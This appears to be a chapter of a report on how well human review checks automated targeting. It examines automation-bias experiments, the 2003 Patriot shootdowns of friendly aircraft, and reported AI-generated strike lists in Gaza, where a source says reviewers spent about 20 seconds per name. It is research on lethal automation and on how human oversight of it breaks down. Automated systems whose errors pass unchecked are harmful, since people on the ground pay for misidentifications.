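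The upper end of that curve is based on few people. The average score for AI background was 0.23 on a scale from zero to one, and only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both factual questions about AI correctly. The advice was also often right, so switching was not always a mistake. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more background in AI made better use of its corrections, and their accuracy rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70.

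Skill at the task had a clearer effect. Respondents who got every practice round wrong later switched their answers on AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right. Respondents also switched more in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points when the advice came from AI. They seem to have relied on the AI when they doubted themselves, which would be reasonable if the AI were better at the task than they were.

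### Soldiers who distrust the machine

The study that comes closest to a real targeting cell found no automation bias. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested a replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would do heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when they received more detail. Shereshevsky concludes that legal scholars have repeated the claim about rubber-stamping without testing it, but warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

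The criticism is fair, and the sample is much larger and more relevant than most. But the experiment compares how people respond to two sources of information, and they can prefer the human source without examining either closely. Suppose reviewers approve 95 percent of nominations from analysts and 90 percent of those from software. The experiment would count this as aversion to the algorithm, but the reviewers may still be approving most of the software's errors. We would need to know which nominations were wrong to find out.

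Extra detail could help or hurt for the same reason. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations reduced aversion and made participants evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. Reviewers might then reject fewer good targets, but a persuasive explanation could also lead them to approve bad ones. One reader's summary of the paper in the comments there adds that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. If so, the catch rate would depend partly on who is reviewing and how recently the enemy attacked.

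Distrusting a machine can also lead to deaths, because people may override it when it is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

Senior American officers also say they are wary. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, giving each nine descriptions of a military AI system in an imaginary war. On a scale from zero to one, their average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those that shared control with a human. It fell to 0.47 for systems that caused the most civilian deaths. One officer wanted strike systems to be more than 95 percent accurate if no human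 could be held accountable.

These answers describe attitudes, and an officer who is wary in a seminar may still click through a list at three in the morning. Lushenko notes that the survey did not reproduce the lost sleep or anxiety of a real crisis. The officers also preferred shared control, and if they trust a system more because a human is involved, a commander may check its output less, assuming that a reviewer already has.

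### When people can check for themselves

People have deferred to machines in simulated decisions to kill. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants uncertain images of possible enemy combatants and civilians. After participants identified each one, a robot agreed or disagreed. Participants reversed their identifications in response to its disagreements, even though these were random. In the first of two experiments, whether the robot was physically in the room or on a screen made no difference. In the second, participants trusted the most humanlike of several virtual robots slightly more than the least humanlike.

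An Australian project found almost the opposite. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which people decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes. Some had help from Athena AI, a commercial system that detects and labels objects on the screen. In fairly simple scenes, where people were confident in what they could see, the labels had no significant effect on their choices. The Australian Army Research Centre argues from related simulations that researchers should stop assuming people always give weight to the software's output.

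The two results fit together if the effect of advice depends on how well people can check it. Holbrook's participants had uncertain images and little else to judge the robot's opinion by. The Australthe participants could see the scene directly and apparently didn't need the labels. The studies differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it agrees with the extra switching that Horowitz and Kahn saw in their harder rounds.

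On that reading, the Australian result is less reassuring for a targeting cell than it looks. Reviewers there seldom see a target directly. They see footage, intercepts and summaries, some of which the software has selected, and this material may contain nothing that could settle whether a man belongs to an armed group.

### Time pressure and long acquaintance

Some of the more direct evidence on haste comes from medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in pathology that tested how people used AI advice under a countdown. It reports that time pressure did not significantly change how often people fell for wrong advice, but made the resulting errors larger because they moved their answers further towards the AI's. Performance dropped markedly under the countdown when people had no advice, and the drop was less evident when they had it. Rushed people may therefore do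 better with software on average but still make larger mistakes when it is wrong. The experiment used a fixed countdown, whereas real pathologists, like targeting staff, usually hurry because more cases are waiting.

Working with a system for longer might teach people when to ignore it, but might also make them fond of it. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre. A robot assisted 41 of them with tasks such as validating targets, and a human assisted the other 21 with the same tasks. At the end, each cadet faced a hypothetical dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice, with five options ranging from four million to six million deaths.

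The assistant first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant, 20 moved towards that option, as did 10 of the 21 with a human assistant. The assistant then advised protecting the civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answers again. Just over half of the 30 ended with the answer they had started with.

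The question had no correct answer, so this isn't automation bias. Tossell and colleagues also didn't include a group that answered three times without advice, and some cadets may have taken the repeated question as a hint to reconsider. Still, about half of them shifted their answers on a question of mass killing after one written recommendation, even though they had known the robot for months. The second shift is more hopeful. It suggests that people who are easily swayed by a recommendation may move back if someone presents the other side, so a cell could benefit from assigning one person to argue against each strike.

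### From a survey to a wartime targeting cell

The experiments provide enough evidence to reject the claim that soldiers automatically defer to machines, but not enough to estimate the catch rate in a real cell. Most of the differences between the experiments and a real cell suggest that the real rate would be lower than the one in the West Point exercise.

One difference is that the machine in the West Point exercise was wrong about half the time, and no force would keep targeting software that bad. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

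Better software can reduce bad strikes even if it makes reviewers less careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an upgrade cuts the error rate from 10 percent to 2, and the reviewers relax so much that their catch rate falls from 60 percent to 20. Out of 1,000 nominations, 40 errors passed review before the upgrade and 16 pass after it, even though the review now catches little. But if the upgrade also lets the software produce 10,000 nominations, 160 errors pass. Delegation can deepen while each nomination becomes safer, and total harm may rise or fall depending on how many more nominations there are.

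Cadets also learned at once whether their practice answers were right, while the reviewer of a mistaken strike in a war may never find out who was in the building. She may therefore gain a lot of experience without getting better at spotting errors, so the lower error rate of well-trained cadets is weak evidence that veterans would do as well.

We can also learn little from ten aircraft in a 12-minute survey about how someone would review the fifteen-hundredth target of a shift. The stakes in a real cell might make a reviewer more careful than a student answering for a little course credit. They might also put pressure on her to approve targets, especially if commanders want more of them or her side is under fire. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures can instruct people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. In that case, a reviewer with no automation bias would still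 approve the algorithm's errors because she was following orders.

Finally, the West Point exercise tested only what people do with advice they receive, so Kahn and colleagues could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. In a targeting cell, the software might fail to flag a school next to the target. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a related problem, in which an AI-enabled workflow can narrow the options before the commander knows that there was a choice. In ordinary automation bias, the commander sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one that the system recommends. Such omissions never appear among the *N* nominations, so reviewers could reject every wrong target on the list and still miss them.

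## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Each time, the Patriot's computer had falsely displayed an incoming missile, and soldiers who could have prevented the launch did not. Unlike the trained models in Maven, the Patriot's software applied criteria that engineers had written in advance, but the soldiers had much the same job as a reviewer in a targeting cell, which was to notice quickly when the machine was wrong. British and American boards investigated both losses, so outsiders know a good deal about what the soldiers saw and how the Army had trained them.

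### What the machine did and what it left to the crew

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station, where two soldiers sit at radar screens. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, travelled with a Patriot unit during the war. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) describes how one soldier selects an object with a joystick to start identifying it, and the officer in the next seat has minutes or seconds to decide what to do.

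The radar follows each object as a "track". The computer classifies the track by comparing its flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria. The categories include aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The computer also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a coded radio query and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. In 2003, the lack of a reply counted towards classifying an object as a hostile missile.

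Patriot has two operating modes. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) says that the system fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises it, but in automatic mode unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He thinks the main fault of the automatic mode is that it is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement.

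Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. The Army first fielded Patriot in 1984 with guidance not to use the automatic mode. It later upgraded Patriot to engage ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to carry out each step. In 1991, crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes Patriot's engagements of ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars as "fully automatic, operator-monitored".

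### The Tornado

Sources date the Tornado's loss to either 22 or 23 March because they use different time zones. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, gives the time as 2348 on 22 March, which was 0248 on 23 March in Kuwait.

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Ground crew had checked its IFF before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches during the flight. As the pilot began his descent, the aircraft's flight path met the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, including many that Iraq did not have. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They queried its IFF, received no reply and fired. The missile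 hit the Tornado at nearly 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard.

The crew had few ways to check the symbol. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They also had no wider picture of the airspace. They could send the encrypted IFF query, Mode 4, but did not have the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The RAF board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. A power failure might have prevented a Mode 1 reply too, although the board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely.

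Nobody above the crew ordered the launch. The rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defence, and the RAF board found that the crew had complied with them. The US investigation reached the same conclusion and found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Sources disagree about how long the crew had to think. The RAF board put it at about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's human-factors work, says less than 10 seconds. The board's figure is probably the better estimate of the time available, because the board was investigating this one event and had witness statements, whereas Hawley mentions his figure in passing while discussing ballistic missiles. The crew may have used only part of that minute.

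The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed them if the symbol had been right. Their training had covered generic threats but had not focused on recognising false alarms.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second check before any launch.

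Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the Patriot site. He mistook it for an enemy missile system, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Nobody was hurt. The pilot chose to fire, so this was not a case of delegation to Patriot.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two Navy F/A-18s near Karbala, on the way back to their aircraft carrier. The date may again depend on the time zone, since *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974*, a user-edited Aviation Safety Network entry, puts the loss at 00:45 local time on 3 April.

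The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official summary. One battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command post, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, operators at a battery nearer the front also detected a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The agreement made the operators "increasingly confident". Riggs's unnamed sources add that the track looked unlike any false one the crew had seen, and that the computer displayed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at Echo Battery, which fired. Before the war, intelligence officers had told the battalion to expect chemical attacks in that area.

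The agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing*, a study of software's role in military accidents, that when nearby Patriot radars tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile track. If that happened here, the batteries' own radars caused the interference, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

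Accounts differ on whether anyone gave the order to fire. According to the official summary, the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. But Hawley says that the battalion's tactical director only gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending to prepare for an engagement. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. Riggs's sources also say that an order to ready the launchers set off an automated launch. Hawley's team had read the inquiry documents, and the two accounts agree, so they are probably right about the order. If so, nobody decided to fire, and the launch was triggered by a step that commanders had added to give people a second look.

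An operator could have pressed a tab to see whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone could look. If the radar was tracking White's aircraft, the speed should have exposed the mistake. Hawley says that the track was false and that the interceptor, on arriving, switched on its own seeker, found no missile and homed in on White's F/A-18, which happened to be there. A false track might have shown a missile's speed, so checking it might not have saved White.

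Riggs also reports two occasions when crews held their fire. About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery's screen showed White's lead aircraft as a ballistic missile. Being farther back gave Alpha's officers more time, and they waited to examine the flight data despite orders to launch. The next day, Echo's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with the battalion. Its officers had the authority to fire but held off because they no longer trusted the system. Both stories are hard to check because they come from anonymous sources and the battalion's data recorders were not working. If they are accurate, crews with the same equipment and training could still exercise a real veto when they had more time or had just seen the system fail.

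### "Undisciplined automation"

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep operators vigilant. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry reports, interviewing specialists and watching crews train.

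American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 percent were fratricides. Ding includes the F-16 incident, in which Patriot did not fire, and gets three out of 12, or 25 percent. Neither figure measures how often operators accepted the software's mistakes, because both omit the tracks that nobody fired at. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. Crews must have rejected some, while others may never have met the criteria for firing.

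Even very accurate software would have raised many false alarms in this war. The Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, a hypothetical rate, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, and nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong.

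Hawley's team traced the accidents to "undisciplined automation", or automating tasks without properly considering how people will perform afterwards. Patriot's designers had given the computer the tasks it could do and expected operators to "take care of" the rest. They paid little attention to what those remaining tasks were, whether people could do them or how to train for them. Tests had already shown that the software misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully fix the problem, and information about it did not reach the crews' training or procedures. The Army never tested its assumption that operators would compensate.

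After Patriot's apparent success in 1991, the organisational culture around it emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Training relied on drills, and the Army tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

Hawley calls the crews' behaviour automation bias but warns against blaming them, because they "did what they had been trained to do". This differs from the automation-bias experiments, whose participants had not been trained to defer to the automation.

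Hawley was not a neutral investigator, because he had written an unpublished paper in 1992 warning against Patriot's automatic mode and the Army had ignored him. But the Army's board and the Defense Science Board also criticised the crews' training and their reliance on automation. Hawley also criticises his own profession, whose specialists had reviewed Patriot for 20 years without raising the alarm.

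His team made two main recommendations in October 2004. The Army should redesign the automation, the operators' roles and the command arrangements so that soldiers, not the automated system, make the final decision to fire. It should also develop more expert crews.

### What the Army changed

The quickest changes came before the assessment. Commanders put launchers on standby soon after the first shootdown. After the second, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, withdrew the units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Since a ballistic missile may arrive before anyone can obtain permission, this largely ended Patriot's role in the war. The batteries did not fire again, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

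The Army began acting on the first recommendation in 2005 and 2006, when it prepared and tested new software and a Fire Coordination Center. The center was a larger team in the battalion command post, modelled on a Navy cruiser's combat information centre, and was meant to take over firing decisions from the two soldiers in the van. Soldiers completed the training events without reaching the performance objectives, and fratricides and the conditions that cause them were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. The request to release the software mostly ignored these problems. The Army kept developing the software, and DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, records user tests of a later version from May 2012 to January 2013. By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had added oversight to the chain of decisions and accepted that the system could be wrong.

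Progress on the second recommendation was slower. By 2007 the Army was revising its training and had demonstrated new methods in the battalion that had shot down White. Hawley called this a tentative first step. Ten years later, crews were practising incidents like those of 2003 and learning to question the system's classifications. But training was not much longer, the Army had not adopted the new approaches that researchers recommended, and soldiers still moved on before they became proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in software tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

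Hawley's 2007 account suggests why training lagged behind software. If a test found an equipment fault, the programme's managers had to produce a plan to fix it before release. If the fault was in training, the Army's evaluators could inform the commands responsible but judged that they had no authority to demand a plan.

Similar errors have happened with systems other than Patriot. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how the crew of a US Navy ship, the USS Gettysburg, shot down a jet from its own carrier group after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile. The Navy relieved the ship's captain in January 2025.

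### Transponders, radios and contracts

Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification of the Tornado to its failed transponder. The RAF board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch. The Defense Science Board also found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly throughout the war and in many earlier exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

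Still, a transponder failure alone should not get an aircraft shot down. Five of the RAF board's eight contributory factors concerned Patriot, including its broad criteria for identifying missiles, its rules of engagement and its crews' training. The defence minister, Caplin (2004), acknowledged to Parliament that the rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft without working IFF. Transponder failure also does little to explain the F/A-18 shootdown, where the main problem seems to have been a false ballistic missile track.

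Failures of command and control explain more. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis on the Tornado shootdown, emphasises that the battery depended on a single means of identification, which failed. With a data link, the crew might have learned from another unit that the aircraft was friendly. The RAF board also found that the planners who set the aircraft's return procedures had not taken the Patriot batteries' positions into account. In the F/A-18 case, however, two batteries and a command post were in contact, and sharing their mistaken classifications increased their confidence. Better communications would have helped only if they had brought in information from outside the Patriot network.

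Ding looks for causes further back, in how the Pentagon buys software. It usually follows a "waterfall" process, in which contractors work from fixed requirements through design and development to testing, and soldiers try the product only near the end, when major changes are expensive. Ding argues that this produces confusing interfaces, leaves hazards undiscovered and makes known ones hard to fix. He contrasts his theory with the view that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly, and with the view that organisations with expert staff and a strong safety culture can prevent them. He thinks better crews could not have reduced the risk much, because the crews had so little time and information.

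That goes too far if Riggs is right that Alpha Battery's officers prevented a shootdown by examining the data. The RAF board's finding that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado also suggests that training mattered more. Some of the causes had little to do with buying software. The Army chose to reduce its crews' training and experience after 1991, and the contractor did not write the rules of engagement.

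But Ding does explain why the misclassification problem lasted so long after tests had revealed it. Much of his evidence comes from Hawley, who makes a similar criticism of the waterfall process, so their accounts are not independent. They are also largely compatible, since Ding explains how the Army came to have a system that misclassified aircraft, and Hawley explains why its crews were poorly placed to catch the mistakes.

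### Which parts of the veto failed

Here is roughly how the five conditions of an effective veto applied in each shootdown. The F/A-18 column follows Hawley's account of the order.

| Condition | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Very short, about a minute | Very short, a matter of seconds |
| Independent information | Failed: one IFF query, no wider air picture | Failed: the radars probably shared the same interference |
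| Competence | Failed: little preparation for false alarms | Failed: the director apparently misunderstood what his order would do |
| Authority | Present | Present, but the director did not realise he was using it |
| Freedom from penalty | No known penalty for holding fire | No known penalty for holding fire |

Both crews clearly lacked the necessary information and competence, and the shortage of time made this harder to correct. A minute might have been enough for a crew that could see the wider air picture or knew that descending aircraft could look like missiles. A crew with neither advantage would have had no particular reason to doubt the symbol even with five minutes, although the software might have corrected itself by then.

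Nobody seems to have threatened to punish a crew for holding fire. But a crew that ignored a real missile could die along with the troops it was protecting, whereas the crews that fired on friendly aircraft faced no discipline. Hawley says the Army's board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch, but Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Fear of a real missile made a veto less likely, but it is a legitimate reason to fire and does not violate the no-penalty condition.

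A script that fired at every track meeting the criteria would also have shot down the Tornado. In the F/A-18 case, the automatic mode was such a script once the launchers were ready. So by the counterfactual test, the machine's classification determined both outcomes. The same arrangement worked well against ballistic missiles, its intended targets. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths.

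### Whether practice had outrun the rules

Hawley writes that automated air defences such as Patriot had operated for roughly 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody clearly defined. Officials considered the requirement met even if control meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". By 2003, practice had moved well ahead of the requirement for human control, nine years before the Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomy in weapons.

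Delegation to Patriot had not run ahead of the rules that most directly governed the crew. The rules of engagement authorised the shot at the Tornado, and the RAF board listed both those rules and Patriot's firing doctrine among the contributory factors. Instructors taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, so a soldier who stopped to question the symbol would have been departing from Army training.

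As the Army added automation, the operators' job gradually changed from controlling engagements to supervising a machine, but Hawley found that procedures and training had not changed to match. Crews were told to trust the machine but not taught when they shouldn't. The delegation was de facto rather than deliberate, because the Army still counted on operators to catch misclassified aircraft.

Patriot is therefore a poor example of soldiers habitually delegating more than their instructions allowed. The instructions already left most of the decision to the machine, while the broader requirement still described a human in control. An outsider in 2002 would have missed this if they knew only the requirement, but could have noticed it by sitting in on a Patriot training course.

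## AI-generated strike lists in Gaza

In the Gaza war, Israeli intelligence officers reportedly approved people for attack from lists that software had drawn up. Nothing in the task itself forced them to decide each case in seconds, as a Patriot crew had to when judging a symbol on a screen. The evidence is weaker than for the two Patriot shootdowns, which official boards investigated. Most of what outsiders know about the lists comes from soldiers who spoke anonymously, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny the central claims.

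The best-known account is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation published on 3 April 2024 by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site Local Call. It drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. That December, the New York Times published *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), an investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets.

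### Three systems

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender used surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to give almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The army trained it on data about known members, and it looked for people who resembled them. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, lists features that such a machine could use, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses. Someone had to decide how high a score made a person a suspect. Four of the officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects, most of them junior.

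The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposed buildings as targets. It combined separate sets of data to point analysts to places that militants might be using. *Lavender and Gospel* quotes an IDF statement that the goal was a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. The IDF may only have wanted the software to be as good as an analyst, but analysts who had stopped checking the recommendations would also produce a complete match.

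"Where's Daddy?" was one of several programs that tracked people already on a list. It alerted a targeting officer when a listed person seemed to have entered the family home, and it was not used to judge whether that person was a militant. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four of the military's digital tools, including these three, and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

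### From a score to a strike

B., a senior officer and one of Abraham's most detailed sources, said that mix-ups over phones caused most of Lavender's mistakes. If a Hamas member gave his phone to his older brother, who had never belonged to the group, the software could identify the brother as the militant and score him above the threshold. B. also said that on days without enough high-scoring targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender's lists also included police officers and civil defence workers.

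An officer then reviews the brother's name. About two weeks into the war, the army gave sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, and officers no longer had to find out why the machine had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence. For a suspected junior militant, they only had to check that the target was male, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks and a woman on the list was probably a mistake. The brother passes this check. B. said he spent "20 seconds" on each target at this stage, and that telling a man's voice from a woman's didn't take long.

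Someone copies the brother's name into a tracking program. Fairly junior officers could do this, and one said he had added about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. When the brother gets home, the program sends an alert, and other software estimates how many civilians are in the house. It reduces the number of residents listed before the war by the share of the neighbourhood that has supposedly left, so if half have gone, a house of ten people counts as five. One officer said the army allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks, and another said up to 15. The strike is within either limit.

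The air force bombed the house, usually with an unguided bomb, because the army didn't want to use expensive ones on junior targets. By then the information could be hours old. One source said the army located a target at 8 p.m. and bombed the building at 3 a.m., but he had moved to another house and two other families were inside. In earlier wars, analysts listened to relatives' phone calls after a strike to learn who had died. The officers said the army dropped this check for junior targets to save time.

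After those 20 seconds, the remaining steps concern where the brother is, who is with him and which bomb to use, and nobody checks again whether he is a militant. Because nobody looks into who died, the army doesn't learn about the mistake.

Kingsley's evidence supports the description of the civilian estimates. Seventeen soldiers and officials described a model that divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate how many residents remained in each. In November 2023, the air force hit a house in a mostly deserted part of Gaza City while aiming at a tunnel. Sixteen people had lived there before the war, and the model would have estimated that a handful remained. Two surviving brothers counted 52 people inside, of whom at least 42 died. American special operations officers began warning the Israelis about the model that month.

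### What 90 percent accuracy means

The army approved the lists after intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. Abraham reports that Lavender correctly identified their affiliation with Hamas 90 percent of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong. If the sample had been 300 people, the plausible range for Lavender's accuracy would be roughly 86 to 93 percent, or between 2,600 and 5,200 wrong names.

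The one-in-ten error rate applies to the people on the list, not to everyone Lavender scored. An error rate of one in ten across everyone it scored would have put more than 200,000 people on the list by mistake. If the list had 3,700 wrong names from a population of 2.3 million, Lavender wrongly marked only about one in 600 of the people who were not militants. The software may therefore have been quite good at distinguishing militants from other people, and the list could still include thousands of people who should not have been on it.

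A sample also gives little information about names that the army added later at a lower threshold. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 90 percent of the first 20,000 names were right, and lowering the threshold added 17,000 names of which 70 percent were right, the list would contain 7,100 wrong names, or 19 percent. None of the officers described a second check after the army lowered the threshold.

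It is also unclear what the checkers counted as a correct identification. Hamas governed Gaza, so police officers and clerks could be affiliated with it without being fighters. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, more than 10 percent of the list may have been people whom the army could not lawfully target. B. read the figure more strictly, to mean that 10 percent of those listed were not in the military wing at all.

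The figure also does not measure how many people Israel killed by mistake, because the army did not strike everyone on the list and nobody has published how many it did strike. It also excludes anyone else killed in a target's house. In 2025 +972 Magazine reported that a classified army database suggested at least 83 percent of the dead in Gaza were civilians. The share could be that high even if Lavender had never made a mistake, since a bomb that kills one correctly identified militant and ten civilian relatives produces a death toll that is 91 percent civilian.

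### Why the check took 20 seconds

B. said he reviewed dozens of people a day, which at 20 seconds each would take less than an hour. The number of names alone doesn't explain why he spent so little time on each, though he presumably had other work and commanders were shouting for more targets.

He explained that the procedure had changed. At first, officers checked the machine's output for errors. Once it seemed to be right most of the time, they checked only that the target had a male voice. The sources said they were essentially told to treat Lavender's decision as an order. Some thought this was sensible. One argued that in wartime it wasn't worth an officer's time to investigate a junior militant. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

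The officers had some independent information on which to base a veto, since they could listen to the phone. But they used it to check whether the speaker was male, which would seldom expose a mistake. The check would catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his brother. The officers apparently had no mandate to reject a man because the evidence against him looked thin. The sources say that nobody required officers to look further, but don't say that anyone was punished for doing so. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". If he described his work accurately, a script that approved every male voice would have made the same decisions.

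This figure comes from one officer, though other sources also described checking only that the target was male. It applies to suspected junior militants in part of the war, and shouldn't be taken as the time Israel spent on every target.

### The Israeli military's reply

In a response to the Guardian, which had received the officers' accounts from +972, the IDF said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or tries to predict who is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack.

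A longer statement from the IDF (2024), published in June 2024 and last updated on 19 October 2026, sets out the procedure. A trained and authorised analyst must identify every target. The analyst may start from a suggestion by the Gospel but must independently examine its basis, and cannot treat someone as a target solely because they are listed in Lavender. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the finding. A third person, an operational commander, decides whether to strike. Staff must assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike separately, never for a whole category of targets.

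The IDF adds that the tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error. According to The Jerusalem Post, the IDF told the Washington Post that the tools had reduced collateral damage. The IDF also says that Hamas puts civilians at risk by placing fighters and weapons among them. Abraham's sources partly agreed about Hamas's conduct, but said that the army had routinely chosen to bomb suspects in homes where there was no military activity.

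The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a lecture an Israeli officer gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023, before the war. "Col. Yoav", who commanded Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said the unit ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. He may have been describing a different tool, or the IDF may not count a ranking by resemblance as a prediction. But the system sounds much more like Lavender as the officers described it than like a database.

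### Whether both accounts can be true

| Question | Abraham's sources | Kingsley's sources | IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | Software that rates people | A database of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses | A database that cross-references intelligence |
| Did a listing suffice? | Yes, for a junior suspect who was male | Yes in some units, no in others | No |
| What did staff check next? | Expected civilian deaths | Expected civilian deaths | The target's identity, then civilian harm and legality |

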